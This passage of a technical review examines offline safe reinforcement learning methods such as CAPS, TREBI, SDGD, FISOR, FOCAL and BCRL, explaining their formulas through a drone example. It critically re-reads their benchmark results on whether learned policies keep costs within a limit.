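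ε is the largest difference in $V_c$ between any two states that could follow the same state and action. It measures how much chance can change the drone's $V_c$ in one step, and it is zero if the world is deterministic.

Chance can push the average cost over the budget. Suppose the drone has 8 seconds left and an action leads, with equal probability, to a state where the least achievable cost is 6 or to one where it is 10. The average is 8, so the action passes. In the first state the drone has 2 seconds to spare, and in the second it goes 2 over. If CAPS uses the spare seconds, as it may, the average cost rises to 9, one more than the budget, and the same thing can happen again at the next step.

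With 300 steps left and ε = 0.1, the slack is 30. If a drone has 8 seconds of its cost limit left, the theorem bounds its expected future cost at 38. Chemingui and colleagues suggest choosing κ to allow for the slack, but a user who wanted a real limit of 20 would have to set κ to 20 − 30 = −10.

They say that ε is small in most of their benchmark tasks, but they give no measurements. That is plausible where the agent can always stop incurring cost. For example, if a drone incurs cost only by speeding, it can slow down anywhere, so $V_c$ is near zero almost everywhere. If the cost is battery use instead, the drone still has to get home, and a gust can add several units to the cost of that trip. Even a one-in-a-million gust counts in full, because ε isn't weighted by probability.

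The theorem also assumes a perfect cost critic. If the critic underestimated costs by 4 units in the example above, the fast proposal would have a predicted cost of 7 and would pass. Chemingui and colleagues say the proof extends easily to bounded errors, but they don't work out the extension. Their settings also include a discount factor of 0.99, so CAPS may have the same mismatch between discounted estimates and undiscounted budgets as CCAC.

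### When the careful policy isn't careful

The two policies share most of their network. A common body turns the state into a list of features, and each policy has its own small output layer, called a head. Chemingui and colleagues compared this design with separately trained policies. The table gives normalised reward, then normalised cost.

| Version | SafetyGymnasium | BulletSafetyGym | MetaDrive |
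|---|---|---|---|
| SAC+BC, separate | 0.00 / 0.38 | 0.25 / 1.24 | −0.04 / 0.15 |
| SAC+BC, shared | 0.37 / 1.02 | 0.55 / 0.29 | 0.31 / 0.63 |
| IQL, separate | 0.34 / 0.77 | 0.56 / 0.84 | 0.34 / 0.48 |
| IQL, shared | 0.36 / 0.75 | 0.57 / 0.79 | 0.36 / 0.51 |

Sharing features made little difference with IQL but greatly improved SAC+BC, whose separate policies earned almost no reward on two of the three groups. One reason is that a policy trained only to minimise cost isn't rewarded for doing the task. On Walker2dVelocity, where a two-legged robot has to walk within a speed limit, the separate SAC+BC cost policy fell over after seven steps, which ended the episode with zero cost. With shared features, the same policy walked for all 1,000 steps, still with zero cost, and earned a reward of 0.79.

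With sharing, the cost-minimising policy may no longer minimise cost. On CarCircle2, the separate SAC+BC cost policy incurred no cost when run alone, while the shared one averaged 176 units. This left CAPS's filter with no safe option, and CAPS averaged 4.98 times the limit across DSRL's three limits for that task. A policy that always incurred 176 would average 5.1 times the limit.

An odder failure appears in CAPS's adaptation test, where Chemingui and colleagues gave the trained IQL version several new limits. The table converts the costs for three tasks back into units.

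| κ | BallCircle, reward / cost | DroneCircle, reward / cost | DroneRun, reward / cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.31 / 0 | 0.33 / 0 | 0.40 / 60 |
| 15 | 0.65 / 8 | 0.54 / 10 | 0.41 / 60 |
| 30 | 0.76 / 23 | 0.58 / 24 | 0.51 / 14 |

On BallCircle and DroneCircle, the reward and cost of CAPS both rise with the limit, and cost stays below the limit. On DroneRun, tightening the limit from 30 to 15 raised the cost from 14 to 60, probably because the policy meant to minimise cost had a higher cost than the one meant to maximise reward. Run alone, they averaged 72 and 32 respectively. CAPS uses the first policy more often when the limit is tight. Its guarantee doesn't cover this case, since it requires the set of policies to include one that actually minimises cost.

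### More policies, or better estimates of them

Adding policies with intermediate trade-offs might seem an obvious improvement, because the drone could then choose medium speed as well as fast or slow. Chemingui and colleagues tried two, four and eight. Going by their published scores, the results over all 38 DSRL tasks were:

| Policies | IQL: average reward | IQL: tasks within the limit | SAC+BC: average reward | SAC+BC: tasks within the limit |
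|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.41 | 34 | 0.40 | 30 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 35 | 0.39 | 32 |
| 8 | 0.39 | 32 | 0.38 | 33 |

Using more than two policies didn't improve average reward. Switching between two policies from step to step can already produce intermediate behavior, as a driver can hold a moderate speed by alternating between the accelerator and the brake. More proposed actions also give the filter more chances to pass one whose cost the critic underestimates. Chemingui and colleagues prefer two policies because that version needs no $\lambda_k$.

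They also tested *off-policy evaluation*, which estimates from a log how well a policy would do even though it didn't produce that log. Their technique, fitted Q-evaluation, trains new critics for each finished policy with Bellman updates that use that policy's own next actions. They then ran the IQL version of CAPS with these critics in place of the originals:

| Critics used by CAPS | Average reward | Average cost |
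|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.41 | 0.69 |
| Fitted evaluation for reward only | 0.39 | 0.70 |
| Fitted evaluation for reward and cost | 0.31 | 0.48 |

Replacing the reward critic had little effect. Replacing both critics made CAPS much too conservative, and on CarCircle reward fell from 0.69 to 0.18. The new cost critics often predicted that every proposal would exceed the limit, so CAPS kept choosing the one with the lowest predicted cost. Chemingui and colleagues suspect the cause is estimation errors, which again matter more for cost than for reward.

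There is probably another cause, which better estimation wouldn't remove. The fitted cost critic for the reward-seeking policy predicts the cost of seeking reward until the end of the flight. In the example with 8 seconds left, one fast stretch followed by careful flying might cost 7, while flying fast all the way might cost 40. Even a perfectly accurate critic would return 40, so the fast proposal would be rejected, although the drone could safely take it and then slow down. The original critic happens to measure the quantity required by a method that can switch at every step.

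### Planning a whole stretch at once

CAPS judges one action at a time, whereas a planner generates the next few dozen states and actions, adds up their cost, and changes the plan if the total exceeds the limit. The older method trains a model to predict the next state and runs it repeatedly, but small errors accumulate from step to step. A diffusion model of the kind DRCORL uses for single actions can also generate a whole trajectory. It starts with random numbers for every state and action and gradually removes the noise from all of them together.

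Lin and colleagues built Trajectory-based REal-time Budget Inference (TREBI) on an existing planner of this kind, called Diffuser. Because they want every trajectory to stay within the limit, they start from the ideal distribution of trajectories for a given κ:

$$q_\kappa(\tau) \;\propto\; \begin{cases} p_\beta(\tau)\, e^{\alpha R(\tau)} & \text{if } C(\tau) \le \kappa, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

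Here $p_\beta$ is the distribution of trajectories in the log and $\alpha$ sets how strongly to favour reward. In other words, discard the trajectories that cost too much and give the rest more weight the more they earn. If the farm's log holds slow, medium and fast flights in equal numbers and $\alpha$ is 0.1, the result is:

| Flight | κ = 10 | κ = 20 | κ = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow (40 cells, 5 seconds) | 100% | 5% | 1% |
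| Medium (70 cells, 20 seconds) | 0% | 95% | 12% |
| Fast (90 cells, 60 seconds) | 0% | 0% | 88% |

This works only if the log contains enough trajectories within the limit κ. Lin and colleagues restrict how far $q_\kappa$ may move from the log, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. Discarding every trajectory that exceeds κ already produces a divergence of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the share of logged trajectories within κ. The divergence is 0.7 if half the trajectories are within κ and 6.9 if one in a thousand is. If it exceeds the permitted divergence, no solution exists.

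Training produces three networks: the diffusion model, a predictor of a plan's reward and a predictor of its cost. At each step of the flight, TREBI then works as follows:

1. It fills several plans with random numbers and sets the first state in each to the drone's actual state.
2. The diffusion model removes a little of the noise.
3. If a plan's predicted cost is within the remaining budget, TREBI nudges the plan in the direction $\alpha \nabla R$, towards more reward. If not, it nudges the plan in the direction $\alpha(\nabla R - n \nabla C)$, which also pushes the cost down.
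4. After repeating steps 2 and 3 until the noise is gone, it picks the plan with the highest predicted reward among those within the budget.
5. The drone carries out only the first action. TREBI subtracts its cost from the budget and plans again.

The constant $n$ penalizes cost, like the multiplier $\lambda$, but only for plans that exceed the limit. One value can therefore work for every threshold if it's high enough. At κ = 10, medium flight is 10 seconds over, so any $n$ above 3 makes it score worse than slow flight. At κ = 19, it's only one second over, so $n$ has to exceed 30. Lin and colleagues set $n$ to 100 or 1,000, depending on the task. On Pendulum, a simple balancing task, raising $n$ at first improved both reward and safety, but both got worse at 10,000 because such a steep penalty disrupts the denoising.

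### Does TREBI fix its threshold in training?

TREBI can adapt to a new budget without retraining, because none of its three networks receives κ and the budget appears only in the test in step 3 and the choice in step 4. Lin and colleagues trained it once and tested it at five budgets. Chemingui and colleagues wrongly group TREBI with methods that rely on a fixed cost threshold during training, so they treat CDT as the only adaptive method among their baselines and leave TREBI out.

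Lin and colleagues tested budgets from 20% to 100% of a maximum, which on the standard robot tasks was the cost of planning with no limit. This range was much wider than in SaFormer's tests on similar logs. On Hopper and Walker2d, nearly every trajectory stayed within budgets of 60% or more. At 40% and 20%, there were tasks on which no method met the budget even on average. As expected from the condition on the log, TREBI did better at low budgets on the "medium-replay" logs than on logs from more skilled policies, because weaker policies move more slowly and so provide more low-cost trajectories.

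The claim that every trajectory is strictly safe applies to planned trajectories, and in a world with chance, the actual flight may not follow the plan. The ideal distribution contains only plans within κ, and the proof bounds the cost of trajectories drawn from that distribution. In the earlier log, one fast flight in 100 cost only 10 seconds, thanks to a headwind. At κ = 10, the formula discards the other 99 but keeps this one, and its high reward gives it so much weight that about 60% of plans would be for fast flight. Replanning at every step limits the damage, because the drone can slow down once the seconds start to add up. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their formulation is exact only in deterministic worlds, and their bound on reward has an extra term for chance.

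Their other tests varied how far ahead to plan and how often. Planning further ahead gave more reward and fewer violations on Pendulum. Planning every fourth step instead of every step reduced reward slightly on one HalfCheetah log and caused hardly any extra violations at most budgets.

### SDGD: the limit as an input, the reward as a nudge

TREBI's cost predictor has a difficult task because the plans it evaluates are still partly noise. If it predicts a low cost for a high-cost plan, TREBI steers the plan towards higher reward when it should be reducing cost. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled Guidance Diffusion for Adaptive Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, report that the correlation between predicted and true cost was low and unstable on several DSRL tasks.

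Their method, Safe Decoupled Guidance Diffusion (SDGD), aims for the same distribution as TREBI but has no cost predictor. Its diffusion model takes the limit as an input and learns what trajectories within that limit look like. The model also learns to remove noise with the limit left blank. At run time, SDGD combines the two outputs:

$$(1 + w)\, s(\tau, \kappa) - w\, s(\tau, \varnothing) ,$$

where $s$ is the direction in which the model would change the noisy plan, $\varnothing$ marks the blank input, and $w$ sets how much to exaggerate the effect of the limit. This technique is called *classifier-free guidance*. Suppose that for some step of the plan, the model would change the speed by +1 with the limit blank and by −1 with the limit given. At $w = 2$, the combined change is $3 \times (-1) - 2 \times 1 = -5$, a much firmer move towards slow flight.

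SDGD then adds $\lambda \nabla R$ to steer towards higher predicted reward, where $\lambda$ is a fixed strength rather than a multiplier adjusted during training. This term can undo the effect of the limit. For example, if the flights with the highest reward in the log are also the fastest, it steers towards higher speed.

To counter this, Chen and colleagues change what the reward predictor learns. If a logged trajectory incurs any cost in its first $f$ steps, they subtract a penalty from its reward, large enough to put that reward below the reward of every trajectory without such an early cost. With rewards between 0 and 1 per step, a 32-step plan and a discount factor of 0.99, the penalty has to exceed 27.5. They check only the first $f$ steps because the drone carries those out before it can plan again, whereas a later plan can still avoid later costs.

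Chen and colleagues support this with an approximate analysis, which shows that the penalty leads to lower cost than an ordinary reward nudge if avoiding cost in the opening steps also tends to lower the total. The analysis doesn't show that the plan meets the limit. The penalty also doesn't depend on κ. On a farm that allows 60 seconds, the drone should fly fast from take-off, but the reward predictor is trained to give a lower score to any plan that starts that way. Consistent with this, Chen and colleagues found that larger values of $f$ made the policy more conservative.

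### Which parts of SDGD matter

Removing the reward nudge lowered reward, and removing the limit from the diffusion model's inputs led to violations. A more informative test swapped the roles, so that the diffusion model took the target reward as an input and a cost predictor supplied the nudge. The table gives reward, then cost as a multiple of the limit.

| Version | CarButton1 | CarButton2 | HopperVelocity | CarRun | DroneRun |
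|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roles swapped | 0.06 / 2.01 | 0.02 / 1.11 | 0.18 / 1.92 | 2.18 / 3.84 | 0.77 / 9.38 |
| SDGD | −0.04 / 0.63 | −0.05 / 0.62 | 0.63 / 0.34 | 0.97 / 0.03 | 0.35 / 0.58 |

The swapped version exceeded the limit on all five tasks, which supports the view that a nudge is a poor way to enforce a limit. On the two CarButton tasks, though, SDGD was safe but achieved little, with a reward slightly below zero.

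The two kinds of guidance need compatible strengths. On MetaDrive with $w = 1$, going from the weakest to the strongest reward nudge raised reward from 0.39 to 0.51 and cost from 0.14 to 1.84 times the limit. With $w = 8$, the same change raised cost only from 0.11 to 0.21 times the limit, but reward fell from 0.41 to 0.31. Without the penalty on costly openings, a stronger nudge also raised reward but worsened compliance with the limit.

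These experiments used one trained model for every limit. On four tasks with limits of 10, 20 and 30, SDGD stayed within each limit and earned more reward as the limit rose. Chen and colleagues also changed the limit during an episode, from 1 to 3 to 10, and the cost stayed below the current limit throughout. As in CCAC's test, the limit only became looser, which is easier to handle than a tightening limit.

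### How long each decision takes

CAPS needs little computation at run time. With two policies, each decision takes one pass through the shared network, plus a reward estimate and a cost estimate for each of the two proposed actions. Chemingui and colleagues report only training times, not run times. On HalfCheetah, training took about 24 minutes with IQL and 44 with SAC+BC, compared with 154 for CDT. With eight policies, CAPS took 33 minutes with IQL and 103 with SAC+BC.

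A diffusion planner runs its network once for every round of denoising, and it repeats the whole process at each time step. On an NVIDIA A6000, a large workstation graphics card, Chen and colleagues measured 2.1 decisions per second for SDGD and 1.1 for TREBI. At those speeds, a 1,000-step driving episode takes about 8 minutes to compute with SDGD and 15 with TREBI. That is tolerable in a simulator, which can pause between decisions. A drone flying at five metres a second would travel more than two metres between SDGD's decisions and about four and a half between TREBI's, assuming it could carry the card.

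Lin and colleagues list slow inference as TREBI's main drawback and suggest starting each plan from the previous one instead of from pure noise. Planning only every fourth step would also raise TREBI's speed to about 4.4 actions per second, but the drone would fly three out of four steps without checking its budget.

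## Can a cost limit be enforced in every state instead of on average?

An average limit allows occasional disasters. For example, nine flights with no cost and a tenth that costs 100 meet a limit of κ = 10. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model*, consider such a limit unacceptable in safety-critical industry and require zero violations in every state. They add that choosing a good κ takes engineering insight, and that the best choice may differ between tasks. (They also write that all earlier offline methods limit only the average, which overlooks TREBI's limit on each flight's total.)

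Zero violations is a sensible goal if the cost is a drone hitting a tree, but not if the cost is battery use, because the drone could then never fly. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (Brahmanage and Kumar, 2026) therefore adapts the same mathematics to costs that add up, and mentions battery levels as an example. Much of the disagreement is about whether the cost should be prevented entirely or kept within a limit.

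### States with no way out

A state is *feasible* if some policy can avoid every future violation from there, and infeasible otherwise. For example, a drone flying straight at trees at 6 metres per second, able only to brake at 2 metres per second squared, needs 9 metres to stop. It can stop in time from 12 metres away, so that state is feasible. At 7 metres the state is already infeasible, because the drone will hit the trees whatever it does, even though it hasn't touched anything yet.

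Control theorists find such states through Hamilton–Jacobi reachability. Let $h(s)$ measure how badly state $s$ breaks the constraint, with zero or less meaning that it doesn't. The *feasible value*

$$V_h^*(s) = \min_\pi \max_t h(s_t)$$

is the worst violation still to come under the policy that keeps it smallest. If $h$ is the depth of the drone inside the trees, and negative outside them, the value is −3 from 12 metres and +2 from 7 metres. The feasible region is the set of states where it is at most zero.

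An ordinary cost critic is poorly suited to enforcing a cost limit in every state. Costs are never negative, so a safe state has a future cost of exactly zero, which a neural network rarely outputs. The feasible value can be well below zero in safe states, so small errors matter only near the boundary between safe and unsafe states.

Zheng and colleagues learn the value from logged moves with the target

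$$(1-\gamma)\,h(s) + \gamma \max\{h(s),\, V_h(s')\} .$$

The method reverses the expectile regression that C2IQL uses for reward, so that it can estimate the value of the best action without evaluating unlogged actions. Suppose that at 12 metres equal numbers of pilots braked, coasted and accelerated for the next second, and that the values of those actions are −3, 3 and 11. Using their mean, 3.7, would wrongly mark the state as infeasible. The reversed regression at a level of 0.9 gives −1.2, which is closer to the true value of −3 for braking, the best action.

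### FISOR: one goal on each side of the boundary

The method of Zheng and colleagues, FISOR, pursues reward in feasible states, using only actions that keep the drone feasible. In infeasible states, where some violation is coming anyway, it ignores reward and tries to make the violation small. The resulting policy is behaviour cloning with each logged action weighted by

$$w(s,a) = \begin{cases} e^{\alpha_1 A_r(s,a)}\;\mathbb{1}[Q_h(s,a) \le 0] & \text{in feasible states,} \\ e^{-\alpha_2 A_h(s,a)} & \text{in infeasible states.} \end{cases}$$

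$Q_h$ is the feasible value after a given action, $A_r$ and $A_h$ are the advantages for reward and violation, and $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ set how strongly the weights depend on these advantages. A diffusion model then learns the weighted policy. The critics don't depend on the policy, so FISOR avoids the unstable loop between critics, policy and multiplier.

κ appears nowhere in this. FISOR produces the same policy for every limit, so a farm that raises its allowance from 20 seconds to 60 gains nothing.

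DSRL records costs instead of distances, so FISOR needs a substitute for $h$. It uses −1 for a state without cost and 25 for a state with any cost. Slow, medium and fast flight then all count as violations, since even slow flight exceeds the safe speed for 5 seconds. Once a violation has begun, the target is 25 whatever the drone does next, so the critic's values don't help the drone end it quickly.

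Random transitions cause a less obvious problem. Training by squared error makes $Q_h$ an average over the possible next states, so the hard constraint is again enforced only on average. For example, if an action has a 3% chance of causing a violation and is otherwise safe, its value is about $0.97 \times (-1) + 0.03 \times 25 = -0.22$, so it counts as feasible. Discounting also limits how far ahead the critic can detect violations. With $\gamma = 0.99$, even a certain violation counts as avoidable if it is more than 324 steps away.

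### FOCAL: the same boundary, a different policy

FOCAL, the method in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, keeps FISOR's division of states but drops the exponential weights, because they magnify errors in the critics. With $\alpha_1 = 3$, for example, overestimating an advantage by 1 makes the weight 20 times too large. FOCAL instead trains a variational autoencoder to generate an action $\hat a$ close to the logged action $a$, while following one critic's slope:

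$$\|a - \hat a\|^2 - \lambda_r Q_r(s,\hat a) \;\text{ if feasible,} \qquad \|a - \hat a\|^2 + \lambda_h Q_h(s,\hat a) \;\text{ if infeasible.}$$

Here $\lambda_r$ and $\lambda_h$ are step sizes. Training minimises whichever expression applies and skips logged actions that look unsafe in a feasible state.

At run time, FOCAL generates 16 candidate actions, discards those with $Q_h > 0$, and takes the remaining one with the highest predicted reward. If none remain, it takes the one with the lowest $Q_h$. It also draws less varied candidates near the boundary. On CarGoal1, this adjustment gave a cost of 0.80 times the limit, compared with 1.36 to 1.63 for three fixed amounts of variation. Less variation wasn't always safer, since on DroneRun the smallest fixed amount gave a cost of 1.33 and the largest gave 0.80.

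Restoring the exponential weights made costs fluctuate more during training on both tasks tested, and the costs sometimes exceeded the limit. FOCAL took 1.4 seconds for 1,000 steps of Walker2dVelocity, compared with about 18 seconds for FISOR.

### How often did single episodes break the rule?

FOCAL's main results still use DSRL's average episode cost, with limits of 10 in SafetyGymnasium and 5 elsewhere. By that measure, FOCAL and FISOR were both safe on all 26 tasks tested.

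For a method that aims at zero violations, the number of tasks with zero average cost is a stricter and more relevant measure. Average cost was 0.00 on 10 of the 26 tasks for FOCAL and on 7 for FISOR. On the rest, each method violated the constraint in some episodes. Even an average of 0.00 is limited evidence, because it comes from 60 episodes. A policy that violates the constraint in one episode in twenty has about a 5% chance of completing 60 without a violation.

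*Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* also compares the critic's classifications with what happened later in the episode. On three tasks, the critic had classed the chosen action as feasible in 12.5% to 25.7% of the steps that preceded or coincided with a violation. The published error rates imply about 970 such steps on CarCircle. Episodes on that task last 300 steps, so at least 4 of the 20 contained a violation. The same calculation gives at least 3 of 20 on DroneRun and 5 of 20 on AntCircle. Yet the main results list CarCircle's average cost as 0.00, presumably from different runs. The paper states that FOCAL offers no state-wise guarantee.

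### A safe set for every budget

The two sides differ less than they seem to if the state includes the remaining budget $b$. The rule that $b$ must never fall below zero then applies in every state and limits the total cost of every flight.

Brahmanage and Kumar build on this in budget-conditioned reachability (BCRL). Let $V_c^*(s)$ be the least expected future cost from state $s$, and $Q_c^*(s,a)$ the least expected cost after taking action $a$ there. For each budget, the safe states and safe actions are

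$$S(b) = \{s : V_c^*(s) \le b\}, \qquad A(s,b) = \{a : Q_c^*(s,a) \le b\} .$$

CAPS applies the same test to its two proposals. In the earlier example, it rejected the fast proposal because the predicted cost was 11 seconds and only 8 were left. BCRL also trains a reward critic and a policy that take $b$ as an input, so the policy can learn to save seconds for a stretch where using them brings more reward.

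Training has three parts:

1. A cost critic learns $Q_c^*$ and $V_c^*$ from the log, ignoring reward. Expectile regression again favours the better logged actions.
2. For each logged move, BCRL draws a budget at random between $Q_c^*(s,a)$ and a maximum, then calculates the budget after the move.
3. The reward critic and the policy learn from these enlarged moves by implicit Q-learning.

The fast action may therefore appear with a budget of 11, 30 or 90, but never with 8. When 8 seconds remain, the policy has only slower flying to imitate. CCAC has to generate over-budget examples and push up their predicted costs, whereas BCRL never creates them. However, BCRL relies on imitation to keep the policy inside the safe set and doesn't check the chosen action at run time.

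### Bad luck and the budget

If nothing is random, the budget update is $b' = (b - c)/\gamma$, where dividing by $\gamma$ accounts for discounting. Brahmanage and Kumar prove that a policy restricted to safe actions then keeps the total discounted cost of each flight within κ, provided that the critic is exact and κ is attainable from the starting state.

With chance involved, plain subtraction can fail. In the earlier gamble between least future costs of 6 and 10, a drone with 8 seconds left went over budget on average if it spent its spare seconds after good luck. BCRL's *soft* update prevents this:

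$$b' = V_c^*(s') + \frac{b - Q_c^*(s,a)}{\gamma} .$$

With $\gamma = 1$, the lucky drone's budget becomes 6 and the unlucky drone's becomes 10, so the average stays at 8. The starting budget is adjusted the same way, with more for difficult starts and less for easy ones. The expected discounted cost is at most κ if the critics are exact, the policy takes only safe actions, and κ is at least as high as the average least cost from the start. Unlike CAPS's bound, this one has no extra term for chance.

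The drawback is that the soft update allows a flight to exceed its energy budget when the wind is bad, even though the battery has no extra charge. The limit is guaranteed for individual flights only in the deterministic case.

The tested policy uses neither update at run time. After $t$ of $H$ steps, with a cost so far of $c_{<t}$, it receives

$$b = (\kappa - c_{<t})\,\frac{1-\gamma^{H-t}}{(1-\gamma)(H-t)} .$$

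This rule spreads the unspent allowance evenly over the remaining steps and discounts it to match the critic's units. For κ = 20, 300 steps and $\gamma = 0.99$, the starting budget is 6.3. The rule is practical, but it relies on plain subtraction, which the paper shows is insufficient when chance is involved, so the soft update's theorem doesn't cover it.

### How much depends on the cost critic

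To test the critic's importance, Brahmanage and Kumar stopped its training early. The table gives cost as a multiple of the limit.

| Task | 20% of training | 50% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarCircle1 | 2.79 | 1.22 | 1.72 | 0.50 |
| CarCircle2 | 2.49 | 3.36 | 1.03 | 0.53 |
| CarGoal1 | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| HopperVelocity | 1.09 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.75 |

A weaker critic turned a safe policy into an unsafe one on the two Circle tasks, so the paper's description of the effect as minor is fair for CarGoal1 but not for those tasks.

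The measured cost also depends on the expectile levels. Raising the level for cost from 0.2 to 0.4 lowered the measured cost on seven of eight tasks but raised it from 0.07 to 3.79 times the limit on BallRun. Raising the level for reward from 0.5 to 0.6 increased the measured cost on DroneRun from 0.54 to 2.75 times the limit. A user with only logged data would have trouble finding the right settings.

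The two budget updates offer another check, because they are identical in a deterministic world with exact critics. Brahmanage and Kumar describe MetaDrive as deterministic, yet the plain update earned a reward of 0.69 there at a cost of 0.81, while the soft update earned 0.48 at a cost of 0.52. The learned critics are probably fairly inexact.

BCRL's average cost was within the limit on all 38 DSRL tasks, but individual episodes went well over. On PointButton1, the mean cost was 0.79 times the limit, with a standard deviation of 2.10. Since costs can't be negative, at least one episode's cost must have been more than five times its limit.

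### A grid and a shipping lane

Outside DSRL, Brahmanage and Kumar first compared BCRL with the best possible policy in a small grid world where moves sometimes go in the wrong direction. Both kept the average cost within the limit. BCRL earned slightly less reward when moves were unreliable, and the gap closed as moves became more reliable.

The second test used two years of data on ship movements in the Singapore Strait. The policy steered one ship in a simulator while the others followed their recorded routes. It earned reward for reaching its goal and incurred a cost at each step within 555 metres of another vessel.

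| Navigator | Time within 555 m of another ship | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|
| Human captains | 30% | 100% |
| BCRL | 26% | 88% |
| CAPS | 23% | 73% |
| CCAC | 11% | 0% |

BCRL made the best compromise among the learned policies, although its improvement over the captains was only slightly larger than the variation between training runs. The recorded ships couldn't react to BCRL as real ships would. The 26% is an average over time, so it doesn't show how close BCRL came to another ship on its worst voyage.

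## What do the DSRL results show about methods that adapt to the threshold?

Three papers each introduce an adaptive method and compare it with other adaptive methods on all 38 DSRL tasks. Chemingui and colleagues introduced CAPS in 2024, Brahmanage and Kumar introduced BCRL in 2026, and Chen and colleagues introduced SDGD the same year. In each comparison, the new method was the safest.

The table counts the tasks on which each method's average cost was within the limit. "Standard" means DSRL's three limits for each simulator, with scores averaged over them. The last row shows the smaller test from the CCAC paper.

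| Source | Limits κ | Tasks | CDT | CAPS | CCAC | SDGD | BCRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemingui and colleagues | standard | 38 | 18 | 34 | – | – | – |
| Brahmanage and Kumar | standard | 38 | 21 | 34 | 22 | – | 38 |
| Chen and colleagues | 10 | 38 | 16 | 21 | 20 | 36 | – |
| Guo and colleagues | 5 or 10 | 9 | – | – | 9 | – | – |

BCRL's 38 and SDGD's 36 come from different limits, so they don't show which method is safer. None of these papers ran both methods, and none ran B2R or RCDT. (Chemingui and colleagues write that CDT was safe on 19 tasks, but only 18 of its costs in their table are at or below 1.)

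### Fewer tasks are safe at tight limits

Chemingui and colleagues also counted the safe tasks at six settings of the limit, without retraining. The first number in each row is the limit for SafetyGymnasium, and the second is for the other two simulators.

| Limits κ | CAPS (IQL) | CAPS (SAC+BC) | CDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 / 5 | 18 | 15 | 11 |
| 20 / 10 | 28 | 24 | 16 |
| 30 / 15 | 31 | 29 | 19 |
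| 40 / 20 | 33 | 32 | 20 |
| 60 / 30 | 33 | 34 | 22 |
| 80 / 40 | 33 | 35 | 25 |

The standard score averages the second, fourth and sixth rows, so it can hide a cost that exceeds the strictest limit. CAPS (IQL) was safe on 28, 33 and 33 tasks at those limits, but on 34 by the averaged score.

CAPS was safe on fewer than half the tasks at the tightest threshold. Chemingui and colleagues consider this reasonable because DSRL's designers had higher thresholds in mind. That is a fair defence, but a user with a strict limit would still get an unsafe policy on most of these tasks.

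Chen and colleagues used a limit of 10 on every task. This equals the strictest standard limit for 17 of the tasks and is half the strictest standard limit for the 21 SafetyGymnasium tasks. CAPS was safe on 21 tasks in their test, compared with 34 in the original paper. The lower count is roughly consistent with the original paper's results at similar limits, so it doesn't indicate a failed replication. In the original paper, CAPS was safe on 7 of the 21 SafetyGymnasium tasks at a limit of 10. On the other 17 tasks, it was safe on 11 at a limit of 5 and 14 at a limit of 15, so it would probably have been safe on 11 to 14 at a limit of 10, for a total of 18 to 21.

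SDGD exceeded the cost limit of 10 on two tasks, PointCircle1 (2.74 times the limit) and DroneCircle (4.56 times). On seven of the 36 tasks it passed, its cost was at least 0.90 times the limit, so a rerun could easily put a few of them over the limit.

FISOR, which tries to avoid all cost and never receives a limit, was safe on 27 tasks in the same test, more than CAPS, CCAC or CDT. A policy that can't adapt can therefore compete with adaptive ones when the only goal is to meet one strict limit.

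### Does the cost follow the limit?

To tell whether a policy adapts to the threshold or is always cautious, we need its cost at each limit, not just a count of safe tasks. An appendix to the CAPS paper reports these costs for CAPS (IQL) and CDT at three settings, and the table converts some of the scores back into units of cost.

| Task | Limits κ | CAPS's costs | CDT's costs |
|---|---|---|---|
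| PointButton1 | 10, 30, 60 | 14, 11, 20 | 96, 108, 116 |
| SwimmerVelocity | 10, 30, 60 | 34, 74, 88 | 10, 29, 57 |
| HalfCheetahVelocity | 10, 30, 60 | 3, 23, 50 | 7, 5, 7 |
| CarCircle | 5, 15, 30 | 0, 9, 24 | 10, 13, 29 |
| Easy road, medium traffic | 5, 15, 30 | 3, 3, 3 | 18, 20, 21 |

On PointButton1, where a small robot has to reach and press the right buttons, CDT's cost rose by only a fifth when the limit rose sixfold, so CDT was hardly responding to its cost target. On SwimmerVelocity, CDT did almost exactly what a user would want and kept its cost just under each of the three limits, while CAPS exceeded all three.

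A method can do well even if its cost doesn't change with the limit. On HalfCheetahVelocity, CDT's cost stayed near 6 at every limit, but its reward was already 0.98, so it had little to gain from incurring more. CAPS had a reward of 0.87 at the tightest limit and needed a cost of 50 to reach 0.97. On the easy road, CAPS's flat cost is a fault, because the car barely drove at any limit and its reward stayed between 0.00 and 0.01.

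As a rough measure across all 38 tasks, we can ask whether a method's cost at least doubled when the limit rose sixfold. By this measure CAPS and CDT each responded on 20 tasks. They differ in where they responded:

| Tasks | CAPS responded | CDT responded |
|---|---|---|
| SafetyGymnasium floor tasks (16) | 5 | 2 |
| All others (22) | 15 | 18 |

CDT's failures to respond to its cost target are mostly in the tasks where a small robot moves among randomly placed obstacles, and its costs there are also very high. CAPS's lead in the number of safe tasks seems to come more from keeping costs low than from following the limit more closely.

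CDT's results also depend on its target rewards. Chemingui and colleagues found that CDT's creators had set these by hand for the standard limits without explaining how they chose them. For other limits, Chemingui and colleagues interpolated or extrapolated from those values. Better targets might have made CDT safer.

For BCRL, Brahmanage and Kumar publish only averages over the three limits. On BallCircle, BCRL's cost averages 0.97 times the limit. If BCRL met all three limits, each of its three ratios of cost to limit must have been at least 0.91, since the other two could be at most 1. Its cost must then have risen from about 9 or 10 at κ = 10 to at least 36 at κ = 40. So BCRL either tracked the limit very closely on this task or exceeded at least one limit, which the average hides. The same reasoning applies to SwimmerVelocity (0.99) and CarRun (0.98).

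SDGD adapted well in Chen and colleagues' four-task test. They report that most of the other methods either exceeded the tighter limits or stayed too cautious at the looser ones.

### One policy against a separate policy for each limit

An adaptive method saves its user from retraining, but this matters little if retraining would give much better policies. BC-Safe is the natural retrained method to compare against, because it was the safest of the 2023 baselines. The CAPS paper leaves it out and describes CDT as the second-best method, but BC-Safe's DSRL score of 31 safe tasks would easily have put it second.

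Brahmanage and Kumar do include it, using DSRL's published scores. Each entry below gives normalised reward, then normalised cost, averaged over the standard limits.

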